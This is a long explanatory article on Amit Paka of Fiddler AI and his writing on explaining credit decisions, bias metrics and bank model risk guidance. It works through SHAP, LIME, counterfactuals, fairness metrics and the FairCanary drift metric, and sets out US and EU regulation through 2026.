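# Amit Paka on bias detection, fairness and regulatory compliance for AI in finance

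## 2019 to early 2020: the case for regulation and for explaining loan decisions

Amit Paka is the co-founder and chief operating officer of Fiddler AI. Since 2019 he has argued in articles, posts and talks that banks, lenders and insurers can use complex AI models lawfully if they explain individual decisions, test for bias and monitor the models in use. According to the biography the AI Accelerator Institute published for his April 2026 talk, he previously led product work at Microsoft, Samsung and PayPal and founded companies that Samsung and PayPal bought. Fiddler sells software for monitoring and explaining models, so he has a commercial interest in the practices he recommends.

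### Opaque models and the duty to give reasons

Lenders have used statistical models for decades to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The traditional model is a logistic regression. A modeller picks a few dozen facts from the applicant's credit file, and the software finds one weight for each. Anyone can read the weights, and an extra late payment shifts the result by the same amount on the model's internal scale, whatever else the file contains.

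Machine learning software takes in hundreds of overlapping facts and finds its own combinations of them. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a report by the American nonprofit research group FinRegLab, gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments strongly predict default when the applicant also owes more than $200,000. No single weight expresses that condition, and a trained model can contain thousands of such conditions that no person wrote down. A modest neural network with 652 inputs and two layers of 30 nodes has about 20,000 weights. All of them can be inspected, but reading them would not explain why the lender refused a particular customer.

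American law requires lenders to know why they turned an applicant down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. *Reg B Adverse Action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, quotes the rule more fully and shows that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

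The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of this duty. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without saying that the period was too short. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

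### Paka's 2019 article and the GDPR

Paka wrote *Regulations to Trust AI Are Here. And it's a Good Thing* for Forbes in 2019, and Fiddler reposted it on its blog on 2 September. He welcomed regulation, arguing that black-box AI exposes companies to customer mistrust and brand damage as well as legal trouble. He also argued that transparency rules would speed up adoption by making customers more willing to trust the results.

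Paka's main example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He read Articles 13 and 22 as giving anyone subject to an automated decision a right to a meaningful explanation. He suggested that publishing source code would hardly help an individual, and that it made more sense to say which inputs the algorithm used and how they influenced its output. If a lender or insurer used a model to deny a loan or a claim, its officer would have to explain how the customer's data affected the decision, or else give "general parameters of the algorithm or model".

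In 2019 lawyers were still arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to explanation, although Paka presented one side of the dispute as settled law. Article 13 requires companies to disclose certain information when they collect personal data, before they make any decision. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that, because of this timing, companies have to explain only how a system works in general. Article 22 restricts purely automated decisions and entitles people to human intervention and to contest the result, but the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, which is not legally binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*,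 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that the provisions together therefore create a right to explanation.

The EU Court of Justice has since taken a position close to Paka's, though by different reasoning. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The duties therefore extend beyond the loan officer in Paka's example to the firm that built the score.

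*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court relied on Article 15, the right of access to one's data, which Paka had not mentioned. It held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

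Paka was right, then, that source code is the wrong answer. His fallback of "general parameters" looks too weak, because the Court wants the customer to be told what happened to her own data. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This differs from a list of influential inputs, which matters for the methods he went on to recommend.

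### How the methods work

Paka claimed that recent research "makes compliance to these regulations feasible", and he named Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. All three produce feature attributions, which give each input a number showing how much it raised or lowered a particular prediction.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the inputs are the players. Write *N* for the full set of *n* inputs and *v(S)* for the score the model gives on average when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of input *i* is

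$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the score when input *i* is added to the inputs already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. The formula averages an input's effect over all these orderings.

In an invented example, a model scores an applicant on two inputs, income and debt, and a higher score is better. When neither input is known, the score is 0.60, the average for all applicants. It is 0.50 when only income is known, 0.40 when only debt is known, and 0.20 when both are known.

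| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two averages add up to −0.40, the change from 0.60 to 0.20. Debt contributed more to this drop than income did, so it would come first on the notice.

Low income alone counts 0.10 against this applicant and high debt alone counts 0.20, but together they count 0.40, which is 0.10 more than their sum. The formula splits that extra 0.10 equally between the two inputs, so the result no longer shows that it came from the combination. The mortgage example raises the same difficulty. FinRegLab points out that a notice listing late payments and the outstanding balance as separate reasons may not make clear that the combination of the two hurt the application.

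The attributions also depend on the starting point. Each could change if 0.60 were the average for applicants who only just qualified instead of the average for everyone. Regulation B leaves the lender a similar choice. Acceptable methods in the CFPB interpretation include picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

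Two inputs give four sets to evaluate, but 652 inputs give 2 to the power of 652, so software for complex models uses shortcuts or samples, and too small a sample gives noisy answers. LIME creates many slight variations on the applicant, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the variations closest to the applicant. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from a baseline case to the real one and adds up how steeply the output responds to each input along the way. It needs a model whose output changes smoothly, so it suits neural networks but doesn't work on ordinary decision trees.

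### Was it feasible?

Paka's own company, Fiddler, took part in the best public test of his claim. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) examined explanation software from Fiddler and six other firms, along with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. FinRegLab carried out the work with researchers at Stanford, and its funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. The published results omit which firm produced which answers, so they are evidence about the methods but not about Fiddler's product.

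The researchers used credit bureau records on more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained two simple models, one of them a logistic regression, on 44 inputs and two complex models on 652 inputs. The complex models were a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees. The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10 percent and treated them as rejected. Five of the companies listed four inputs that drove each rejection, and the researchers added four open-source entries of their own.

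Nobody knows the true reasons inside a complex model, so the researchers couldn't check the explanations directly and devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on the four listed inputs. If those inputs explain the rejection, the matching applicants should be rejected too. In the second, they improved the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk dropped. Both tests used four randomly chosen inputs as the benchmark. The table gives average results for the complex models, along with the overlap between the lists that any two tools of the same type produced for the same person.

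| How the tool chose its four inputs | Lookalikes who pass | Rejected applicants who pass after the improvements | Inputs in common, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful values | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
| At random | 33% | 2% | – |

SHAP does well here, at least when the user ranks inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk. Other entries ran SHAP but ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, and between 15 and 24 percent of the lookalikes passed with those. This is probably because ranking by absolute size can select an input that helped the applicant. For example, a long credit history might lower a person's predicted risk by more than any other input raised it. It would then be listed as the main reason for refusal, which would put a false statement on a legal notice.

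LIME, which Paka also recommended, was barely better than chance on the complex models. It did respectably on the logistic regression, though people can already read that sort of model. There, 18 percent of lookalikes passed, compared with 27 percent for random inputs, and in the improvement test LIME reduced predicted risk by more than SHAP did.

Even the good tools often gave different answers. Two of them, both SHAP tools, shared fewer than two of the four inputs each listed when explaining the same rejection by the same complex model. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of this to fine-grained data, since one tool may list 30-day delinquencies and another 60-day delinquencies. When they sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories, the overlap rose to 2.25 out of four, which still left almost half of each list different.

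The companies also had the harder task of finding changes that would get each rejected applicant approved within a year. ECOA does not require this, but it is close to what the EU Court meant by a change in the data producing a different result. On average, the proposed changes worked for 80 percent of applicants with the logistic regression, 36 percent with XGBoost and 27 percent with the large neural network. One tool reached 98 percent on XGBoost by proposing an average of 235 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, none of the inputs that a company listed as reasons for refusal were among those it proposed changing.

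This evidence supports Paka's word "feasible" for one step of explaining a refusal. A lender that chooses and configures its tool well can find inputs that really are connected with the refusal. Blattner and colleagues could not test the next step, translating those inputs into the phrases that customers read, partly because the credit bureau had them conceal the names of some inputs from the companies. They also warn that their models had not gone through the repeated testing that a lender's models would.

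Paka's article also doesn't discuss building a simpler model in the first place, which would make the whole apparatus less necessary. FinRegLab reports that advocates believe well-designed interpretable models predict as well as opaque ones, while opponents expect them to be less accurate. The study gives the advocates some support. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. XGBoost scored 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820. Four of the companies submitted six models of their own, including one designed for transparency with only 20 inputs and an XGBoost model with constraints on the direction in which inputs could push the score. The lowest score among the six was 0.844, so these two models scored at most 0.027 below the first XGBoost model. Across millions of loans that difference may be worth a lot of money,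 but a lender could reasonably accept it.

### What American regulators require now

The CFPB later addressed algorithms directly in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that lenders must give specific reasons in denial notices even when their decisions rest on complex algorithms. It also reminded lenders who use approximate explanation methods, a description that fits SHAP and LIME, that they must validate the accuracy of those methods. A further circular, 2023-03, warned against reasons that are "overly broad, vague", as quoted by Compliance Alliance.

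The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of others, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) summarises the agency's view that guidance of this kind is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights.

The withdrawal did not change the underlying duty. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the official interpretation, which was still on the agency's website in August 2026, still requires those reasons to describe accurately what the lender scored. A lender that cannot explain its model's refusals is in breach now, as it would have been in 2022. The withdrawal did remove the explicit instruction to check the explanation method and the warning against vagueness, and the study suggests that both were useful.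 The interpretation lets lenders use any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons with average scores that it describes. Nobody has shown how similar SHAP's results are to those, and when two good tools differ on half their reasons, a lender has some room to choose the list that suits it better.

### Alternative data

Paka returned to lending in *Fed Opens Up Alternative Data*, a post of 6 December 2019. Five federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, had just issued a joint statement on using information from outside the traditional credit file. They gave the example of cash flow data, which a lender could use, with the applicant's permission, to work out income and spending and so assess someone with irregular earnings, such as a gig worker. Paka called this a potential boon for lenders who had been competing for the same limited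 pool of customers. He argued that using new data at scale would require new algorithms, most obviously machine learning, and that these would bring problems of bias and of explaining refusals. He proposed building explanation into every stage, from selecting the data to monitoring the finished model.

The case for more data is strong. FinRegLab reports that about 20 percent of American adults, and almost 30 percent of Black and Hispanic consumers, have too little credit history for the most widely used scores. But using more data is less closely tied to machine learning than Paka suggested. Lenders can add cash-flow figures to an ordinary regression, which may widen access to credit without the opacity of machine learning.

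Paka noticed that the agencies had not said which data lenders should avoid, and he mentioned social media as a candidate. Explanation software can show that a person's search history or circle of contacts lowered a score, but it can't determine whether a lender should use such facts. FinRegLab notes that they may predict default without any clear causal connection to it, and may also correlate with race. Blattner and colleagues used only credit bureau records in their tests, so their results don't show how well SHAP would explain a refusal based on months of bank transactions.

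## 2020 to 2021: bank model risk rules and the "AI validator"

In 2011, American regulators published advice on how banks should decide whether a model is good enough to use. In 2020 and early 2021, Paka wrote three articles arguing that banks should extend their existing routine for checking models to machine learning, and that they would need explanation software to do it.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

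The advice came in a letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after its number. The letter had a longer document attached, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be partly or wholly expert judgment if the output is a number. A credit scoring model therefore counts, whether it is a logistic regression or a neural network. They said model risk comes mainly from errors in a model or from misuse of a sound one, such as applying it to a market it was not built for.

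The regulators expected developers to start with a clear statement of purpose, show that their data suited it, and test the model on extreme values as well as ordinary ones. People who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval would then validate it. The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive and skill to find faults and enough influence to get the model changed.

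Validators first examine a model's design and the evidence for it. They alter inputs slightly, one at a time and several together, to see whether the output jumps. Once the model is in use, the bank keeps checking that the incoming data are accurate and compares the results with those of other models. It also tracks how often staff override the model, since frequent overrides suggest that it needs revising. The bank then compares predictions with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. A prediction of default within two years takes two years to check fully, so the regulators also wanted early-warning measures for such models. Banks were to review every model at least once a year.

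The board of directors had ultimate responsibility. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and document them clearly enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand it. The same principles applied to models bought from vendors.

Banks commonly divide this work into three lines of defense. The business team that owns and builds the model is the first, the risk management team that checks it is the second, and internal audit, which checks that the other two are doing their jobs, is the third. The phrase does not appear in the 2011 guidance, which divides the roles into ownership, controls and compliance and leaves banks to assign them. But the three lines fit the guidance, because the regulators wanted control staff to have the power to restrict a model's use and did not want auditors to repeat the validators' work.

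### The AI validator

Paka linked this routine to explanation software in a Forbes article in early 2020. Fiddler's blog has only a three-paragraph summary of the article, *Responsible AI With Model Risk Management*. According to the summary, the 2008 financial crisis led to new requirements that encouraged banks to model their risks, and banks were now adopting machine learning systems that brought risks of their own. The summary describes model risk management as "ideally suited to the application of explainability".

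On 17 November 2020, in Fiddler AI's *AI in Banking*, Paka argued that machine learning models were opaque, that their performance could change with the data they received, and that traditional monitoring products could not handle either problem. Leading banks, he wrote, had begun to add AI governance teams to their risk management departments. These teams included "AI validators", who needed a data science background similar to the developers' so that they could "break the model quickly". He did not name any bank with such a team, though he said the research firm Gartner had documented the trend.

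The validator starts with the developers' documentation, which covers where the data came from, the modelling approach and its assumptions, and then tests how the model behaves for individual applicants, for groups and for all applicants. The results can differ between these levels. For example, a model might rely mainly on income across all applicants but mainly on the age of the bank account for the self-employed, and an average over all applicants would not show this.

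The validator then runs adversarial tests, looking for changes to the inputs that cause the model to make a bad decision. For example, splitting one debt into two smaller ones might lift an applicant over the pass mark. Dishonest applicants would eventually discover this, so the bank should find it first. The 2011 guidance already recommended changing inputs to look for instability, but an adversarial tester searches for the worst case.

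Paka also listed four questions that a validator should be able to answer about credit decisions:

1. Which inputs had most influence on approvals and refusals, overall or within a group?
2. Which inputs were responsible for the decision on one applicant?
3. Does anything about an applicant stand out from the rest of their group?
4. What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision?

Feature attributions, such as Shapley values, address the first two. They can also help with the third, because an attribution far outside the group's usual range may point to an error in the file. The fourth needs a different method.

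### The smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to differ for the model to reach another decision. Take an invented score in which income is in thousands of dollars a year and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on debt payments:

$$\text{score}=0.5+0.004\,(\text{income}-50)-0.01\,(\text{debt ratio}-30)$$

Applicants pass with a score of 0.40 or more. Someone with an income of 40 thousand and a debt ratio of 45 scores 0.5 − 0.04 − 0.15 = 0.31, which is 0.09 too low. Each point off the debt ratio adds 0.01, so cutting the ratio to 36 is enough. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.004, so the applicant could instead raise income by 22.5 thousand, to 62.5 thousand.

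The applicant could not learn this from a list of reasons. If 50 and 30 are the averages, income accounts for −0.04 of the score and debt for −0.15, so both are true reasons for the low result. But raising income to the average would lift the score only to 0.35, and the bank would still refuse.

The answer to Paka's question depends on how one measures which change is smaller. In percentage terms, the debt change is smaller, because the applicant would have to cut the debt ratio by 20 percent or raise income by 56 percent. Software often compares each change with how much applicants typically differ. If incomes typically vary by 30 thousand and debt ratios by 10 points, the income change is smaller, at 0.75 of the usual variation compared with 0.9 for the debt change. A combination of changes would also work, such as an income of 50 thousand with a debt ratio of 40.

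The calculation so far also treats income and the debt ratio as independent, although a higher income lowers the ratio. This applicant pays 18 thousand dollars a year on debt. If the payments stay the same and income rises by 6.6 thousand dollars to about 46.6 thousand, the ratio falls to 38.6 percent and the score reaches 0.40. A tool that ignored this connection would overstate the required increase in income as 22.5 thousand dollars a year.

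A complex model has no short formula to solve, so software has to search for a change that would lead to approval. In FinRegLab's tests, it usually failed to find one. A validator can check a proposed change immediately by running the model on the altered file, but this won't show whether a smaller change would also work. Validators can also use counterfactuals to find faults in the model. If the easiest way to get approved is to take out another loan, the model is rewarding something the lender probably doesn't want to reward.

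### What explanations leave out

After launch, Paka's validators keep monitoring the model, partly for compliance and partly because changes in the data can lead to bad decisions. The 2011 guidance also included ongoing monitoring, but Paka leaves out the comparison with outcomes. The techniques he describes show how a model behaves but not whether the people it approved repaid their loans, so they can miss a model that is stable and easy to explain but wrong.

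Paka came closer to admitting this two months later in *Supporting Responsible Use of AI in Financial Services* (29 January 2021), which discussed a speech by Lael Brainard, then a governor of the Federal Reserve. He accepted that an accurate explanation does not guarantee a robust and fair model. He also accepted that explanations produced by probing an opaque model may be less reliable than those from a model simple enough to read, and that banks would have to decide when they needed a simpler model. His 2019 article had not discussed that choice.

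Paka also took up Brainard's point that a good explanation depends on who is asking. A developer needs more detail than a compliance officer, and a rejected applicant needs an explanation they can act on. He concluded that banks needed a system that served all of these people, roughly the kind Fiddler sells.

If developers, validators and auditors all use one explanation product, an error in it can mislead all three lines of defense, a drawback Paka didn't mention. The 2011 guidance warned that risks can add up when several models rely on the same methods, and the same reasoning applies to the tools for checking them. Software that calculates SHAP values also uses mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, so it arguably met the 2011 definition of a model and needed validating itself. Validation would have been worthwhile because FinRegLab often found good tools disagreeing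 about the same refusal.

### Does good model risk management satisfy fair-lending law?

Paka gave banks two compliance reasons for buying better tools: anti-discrimination laws such as ECOA, and the model risk guidance. Meeting one does not mean meeting the other, and he did not claim that it did. The 2011 guidance addresses harm to the bank, such as financial loss, poor decisions and a damaged reputation, and does not mention fair lending.

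Suppose adding applicants' sex to a lender's model improved its predictions of default. A comparison with outcomes would favour the change, but ECOA would forbid it. Conversely, a model could approve men and women at equal rates and give accurate reasons for every refusal, yet badly underestimate how many borrowers will default.

Records of where the data came from and explanations of individual decisions are useful to both validators and fair-lending lawyers. But the two groups are looking for different things, even when they use the same word. In the 2011 guidance, a data proxy is a substitute for data the bank lacks, and developers should identify and justify it. Paka uses "proxy bias" to mean that an input correlated with race, for example, can bring race into a model that officially leaves it out. A bank can therefore document all its substitute data without checking for proxy bias.

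Regulators have treated the two aims as related but distinct. The 2021 *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued jointly by the CFPB and the bank regulators, mentions both using AI in a "safe and sound manner" and complying with the law.

### Did the guidance require validation?

Paka wrote that SR 11-7 and the OCC "require every model" to pass validation before launch, which overstates both the legal force of the guidance and what it said. Supervisory guidance describes what regulators regard as good practice, and a bank does not break the law merely by departing from it. The 2011 document mostly describes what banks "should" do, whereas the separate capital rules cited in one of its footnotes contain "explicit validation requirements" for the banks they cover.

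The guidance also allowed exceptions. If a bank had too little data to validate a model before using it, it could still use the model, provided it documented the gap, told users and senior managers, and applied other controls. Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions.

Although the guidance alone did not legally compel a bank to validate its lending models, a bank in 2020 had good reason to do so. The guidance set out "supervisory expectations", and examiners could act against a bank whose neglect of its models amounted to an unsafe practice.

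### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The revised guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
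|---|---|---|
| Banks addressed | All those the two regulators supervised, according to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with exceptions such as too little data | General practice, with exceptions such as urgent business need |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Interpretability measures | Not mentioned | One possible way to check a model's design |
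| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. Paka's word "require" is therefore less accurate now than it was in 2020, and a bank that would buy validation tools only to satisfy its examiners has less reason to buy them.

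The new guidance also departs from Paka's "every model". It ties how much checking a model needs to materiality, which depends on how much business rests on the model and what the bank uses it for. A bank may only need to keep a model it considers immaterial on a list and watch for changes. Paka's main example fits the guidance better. A complex model that decides a large share of a big bank's loan applications would rank high on both materiality and inherent risk, so it would still warrant thorough validation and monitoring. Smaller lenders mostly fall outside the guidance, though they still have to give applicants accurate reasons under ECOA.

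The regulators have also moved closer to Paka's view on methods, and now name interpretability measures as a practical option when a model's theory is hard to assess. They put less weight on the organisational structure he described. Validators still need expertise and enough independence to be objective, but the quality of their work depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how a bank organises its departments, so a bank can have people do the AI validator's job without creating the post.

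SR 26-2 does not mention fair lending, which remains a separate matter. At the same time, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. That guidance had an appendix on safety and compliance issues.

SR 26-2 still covers conventional machine learning, including the kind of credit model Paka had in mind in 2020. The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because both were "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for these systems through their own risk management. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. In May, the law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It noted that the OCC had listed lack of explainability and unsettled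 validation methods among the problems of advanced AI. The consultation was still at the planning stage in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems, including those involved in credit decisions. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. It suggests that controls should depend more on the possible consequences of failure than on how sophisticated the system is, so a simple agent that can start payments may need closer control than an advanced model that helps draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when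 it classifies these risks. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable standards and leaves banks' existing legal obligations unchanged.

Fiddler AI now advertises "audit evidence" for SR 26-2 on a page about its controls for AI agents and models in financial services. A bank could use this evidence for a conventional credit model, but SR 26-2 does not apply to AI agents.

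## 2020 to 2022: measuring bias before and after deployment

A bank needs a fairness metric to find out whether a credit model treats groups differently, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. The metric is a formula that compares the model's outputs or errors between groups. Paka wrote about the subject on the blog of his company, Fiddler AI. The blog's index of posts on bias credits him with *How to Build a Fair AI System*, from 29 October 2020, and with two later posts about specific metrics and the software for calculating them.

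### Four ways to compare groups

Demographic parity holds when a lender approves the same share of applicants in each group. The disparate impact ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher, measures how far the lender is from parity. If the lender approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from American hiring practice, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign.

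Equality of opportunity means that, among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share in each group. Lenders can't measure it fully, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Calibration means that if a score of 0.90 represents a 90 percent chance of repaying, about 90 percent of the people with that score in each group should repay.

These conditions can conflict. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants, the model gives each applicant one of two scores, and the lender approves those who score above 0.70.

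| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.90 | 80 people, 72 would repay | 40 people, 36 would repay |
| Score 0.40 | 20 people, 8 would repay | 60 people, 24 would repay |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 60% |

The score is calibrated, since a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups. But the approval ratio is only 0.50, and people in group B who would repay are much less likely to get a loan. To approve 90 percent of them, the lender would have to accept another 45 people who score 0.40, and could expect 27 of those to default. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) cites earlier proofs that no model can in general satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. A lender therefore has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before it measures bias.

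### Which metrics have legal backing?

Paka acknowledged in a 2019 article, which Fiddler reposted, that researchers had not agreed on the right metrics, and added that some approaches, "like equality of opportunity", were already required by law in hiring. That is the wrong metric, because the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines on employee selection that federal agencies issued in 1978, compares the rates at which groups pass. An employer that hires 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold even if it hired equal shares of the qualified men and women. Qualifications matter later, if the employer has to defend its selection method as necessary for the job.

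In 2021, Paka made a broader claim in Fiddler AI's *Introducing Bias Detector*, saying that four metrics "have legal precedence": disparate impact, demographic parity, equal opportunity and group benefit. The post launched a tool that started with these metrics and tested models before and after deployment. Group benefit compares how often the model predicts an event in a group with how often the event happens there. This is a rough check on calibration, and it can miss errors that cancel out within the group. The post names several anti-discrimination laws but no case or rule that uses equal opportunity or group benefit.

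Disparate impact has the strongest claim to legal support, though a low ratio alone has never been enough to prove a violation. According to *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, a plaintiff in a lending case must identify a specific practice that causes a statistically significant disparity. The lender can then defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the only business purpose courts have accepted is assessing creditworthiness.

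The Bias Detector post is stronger on practical problems. Paka gave zip codes in home lending as an example of proxy bias. He also warned against checking one protected attribute at a time. A lender could approve half the applicants of each race and half of each sex by approving only white men and Black women. The tool could apply its metrics to groups defined by several attributes, but the groups shrink with each attribute added, and a small group's approval rate can swing by chance.

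### Drift and the QDD metric

Paka argued in Fiddler AI's *FairCanary* on 5 August 2022 that a model that is fair at launch can become unfair through drift, a change in the incoming data or in how inputs relate to outcomes. Bank guidance already called for monitoring a model's performance. Paka thought monitoring its fairness was at least as important, and said few companies did it.

Avijit Ghosh and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and Aalok Shanbhag of Snap developed the method Paka presented, though his post calls their paper "our research paper". The three thank people at Fiddler for suggestions, and their code is in Fiddler's public repository, so the company was involved.

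Their metric, Quantile Demographic Drift (QDD), compares two groups' scores at matching ranks. It needs no pass mark, and it doesn't depend on knowing who repaid, which a lender may not learn for years. The user sorts each group by score and divides it into the same number of equal bins, such as the top tenth, the next tenth and so on. For bin *b*, with *N₁* people from one group and *N₂* from the other, the metric is the difference between their average scores:

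$$\text{QDD}_b=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{n=1}^{N_1}S_{1,n}-\frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{n=1}^{N_2}S_{2,n}$$

Suppose four applicants in group A score 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and four in group B score 0.72, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.30. At a pass mark of 0.70, the lender approves two from each group, so the disparate impact ratio is 1. With two bins, QDD is 0.85 − 0.715 = 0.135 in the top half and 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 in the bottom half. These gaps can affect approvals if the lender moves the pass mark. At 0.55, it approves three from A but still two from B, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

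The number of bins affects which differences the user sees. With a single bin, QDD is the difference between the two average scores, so a gap favouring A at the top could cancel out one favouring B at the bottom. A QDD of zero in every bin guarantees that the two sets of scores are identical only if everyone has their own bin.

### Tracing a gap to its causes

Ghosh and colleagues also worked out how to divide the gap among the model's inputs, using the same feature attributions that lenders calculate to explain individual decisions. For each input *f*, they subtract its average attribution in one group's bin from its average attribution in the other's:

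$$\text{QDDA}_{b,f}=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{n=1}^{N_1}a_{1,n,f}-\frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{n=1}^{N_2}a_{2,n,f}$$

Here *a* is one person's attribution for input *f*. With both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a person's attributions add up to the difference between that person's score and a common baseline. The subtraction cancels the baseline, so the results for all the inputs add up to QDD.

For example, the bottom halves of groups A and B might have average scores of 0.55 and 0.35, against a baseline of 0.60. If income lowered the scores by an average of 0.02 in A and 0.14 in B, it accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 gap. If debt lowered them by 0.03 and 0.11, it accounts for the remaining 0.08. A company that already stores explanations for every applicant can make this calculation for any pair of groups with little extra computation, whereas earlier methods had to start again for each pair. Ghosh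 and colleagues acknowledge that the result can depend on the explanation method.

They tested the system on invented data about job seekers, with a formula that predicted salaries from education, experience, location and type of engineering. The formula did not use sex. They generated 20,000 people a day for three days, and on the second day they simulated a software fault that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as an ordinary graduate. This cut those women's predicted salaries by $20,000. QDD, calculated as women's average minus men's, fell from $156 to −$8,677 and returned to normal once they removed the fault. The system correctly attributed most of the change to education.

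Only a fifth of the job seekers in the stated design had postgraduate degrees, so the fault should have lowered women's average by about $4,000. The reported drop is twice that, and the paper does not explain why.

Ghosh and colleagues then asked whether two standard metrics would have triggered an alert on the second day. They set the alerts to trigger if the ratio fell below 0.80 or the difference exceeded 20 percentage points. The approximate shares of men and women in this table were calculated from the ratios and differences they report.

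| Salary cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 99% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| $100,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.85 | 8.3 |
| $200,000 | 3% | 2% | 0.66 | 1.0 |

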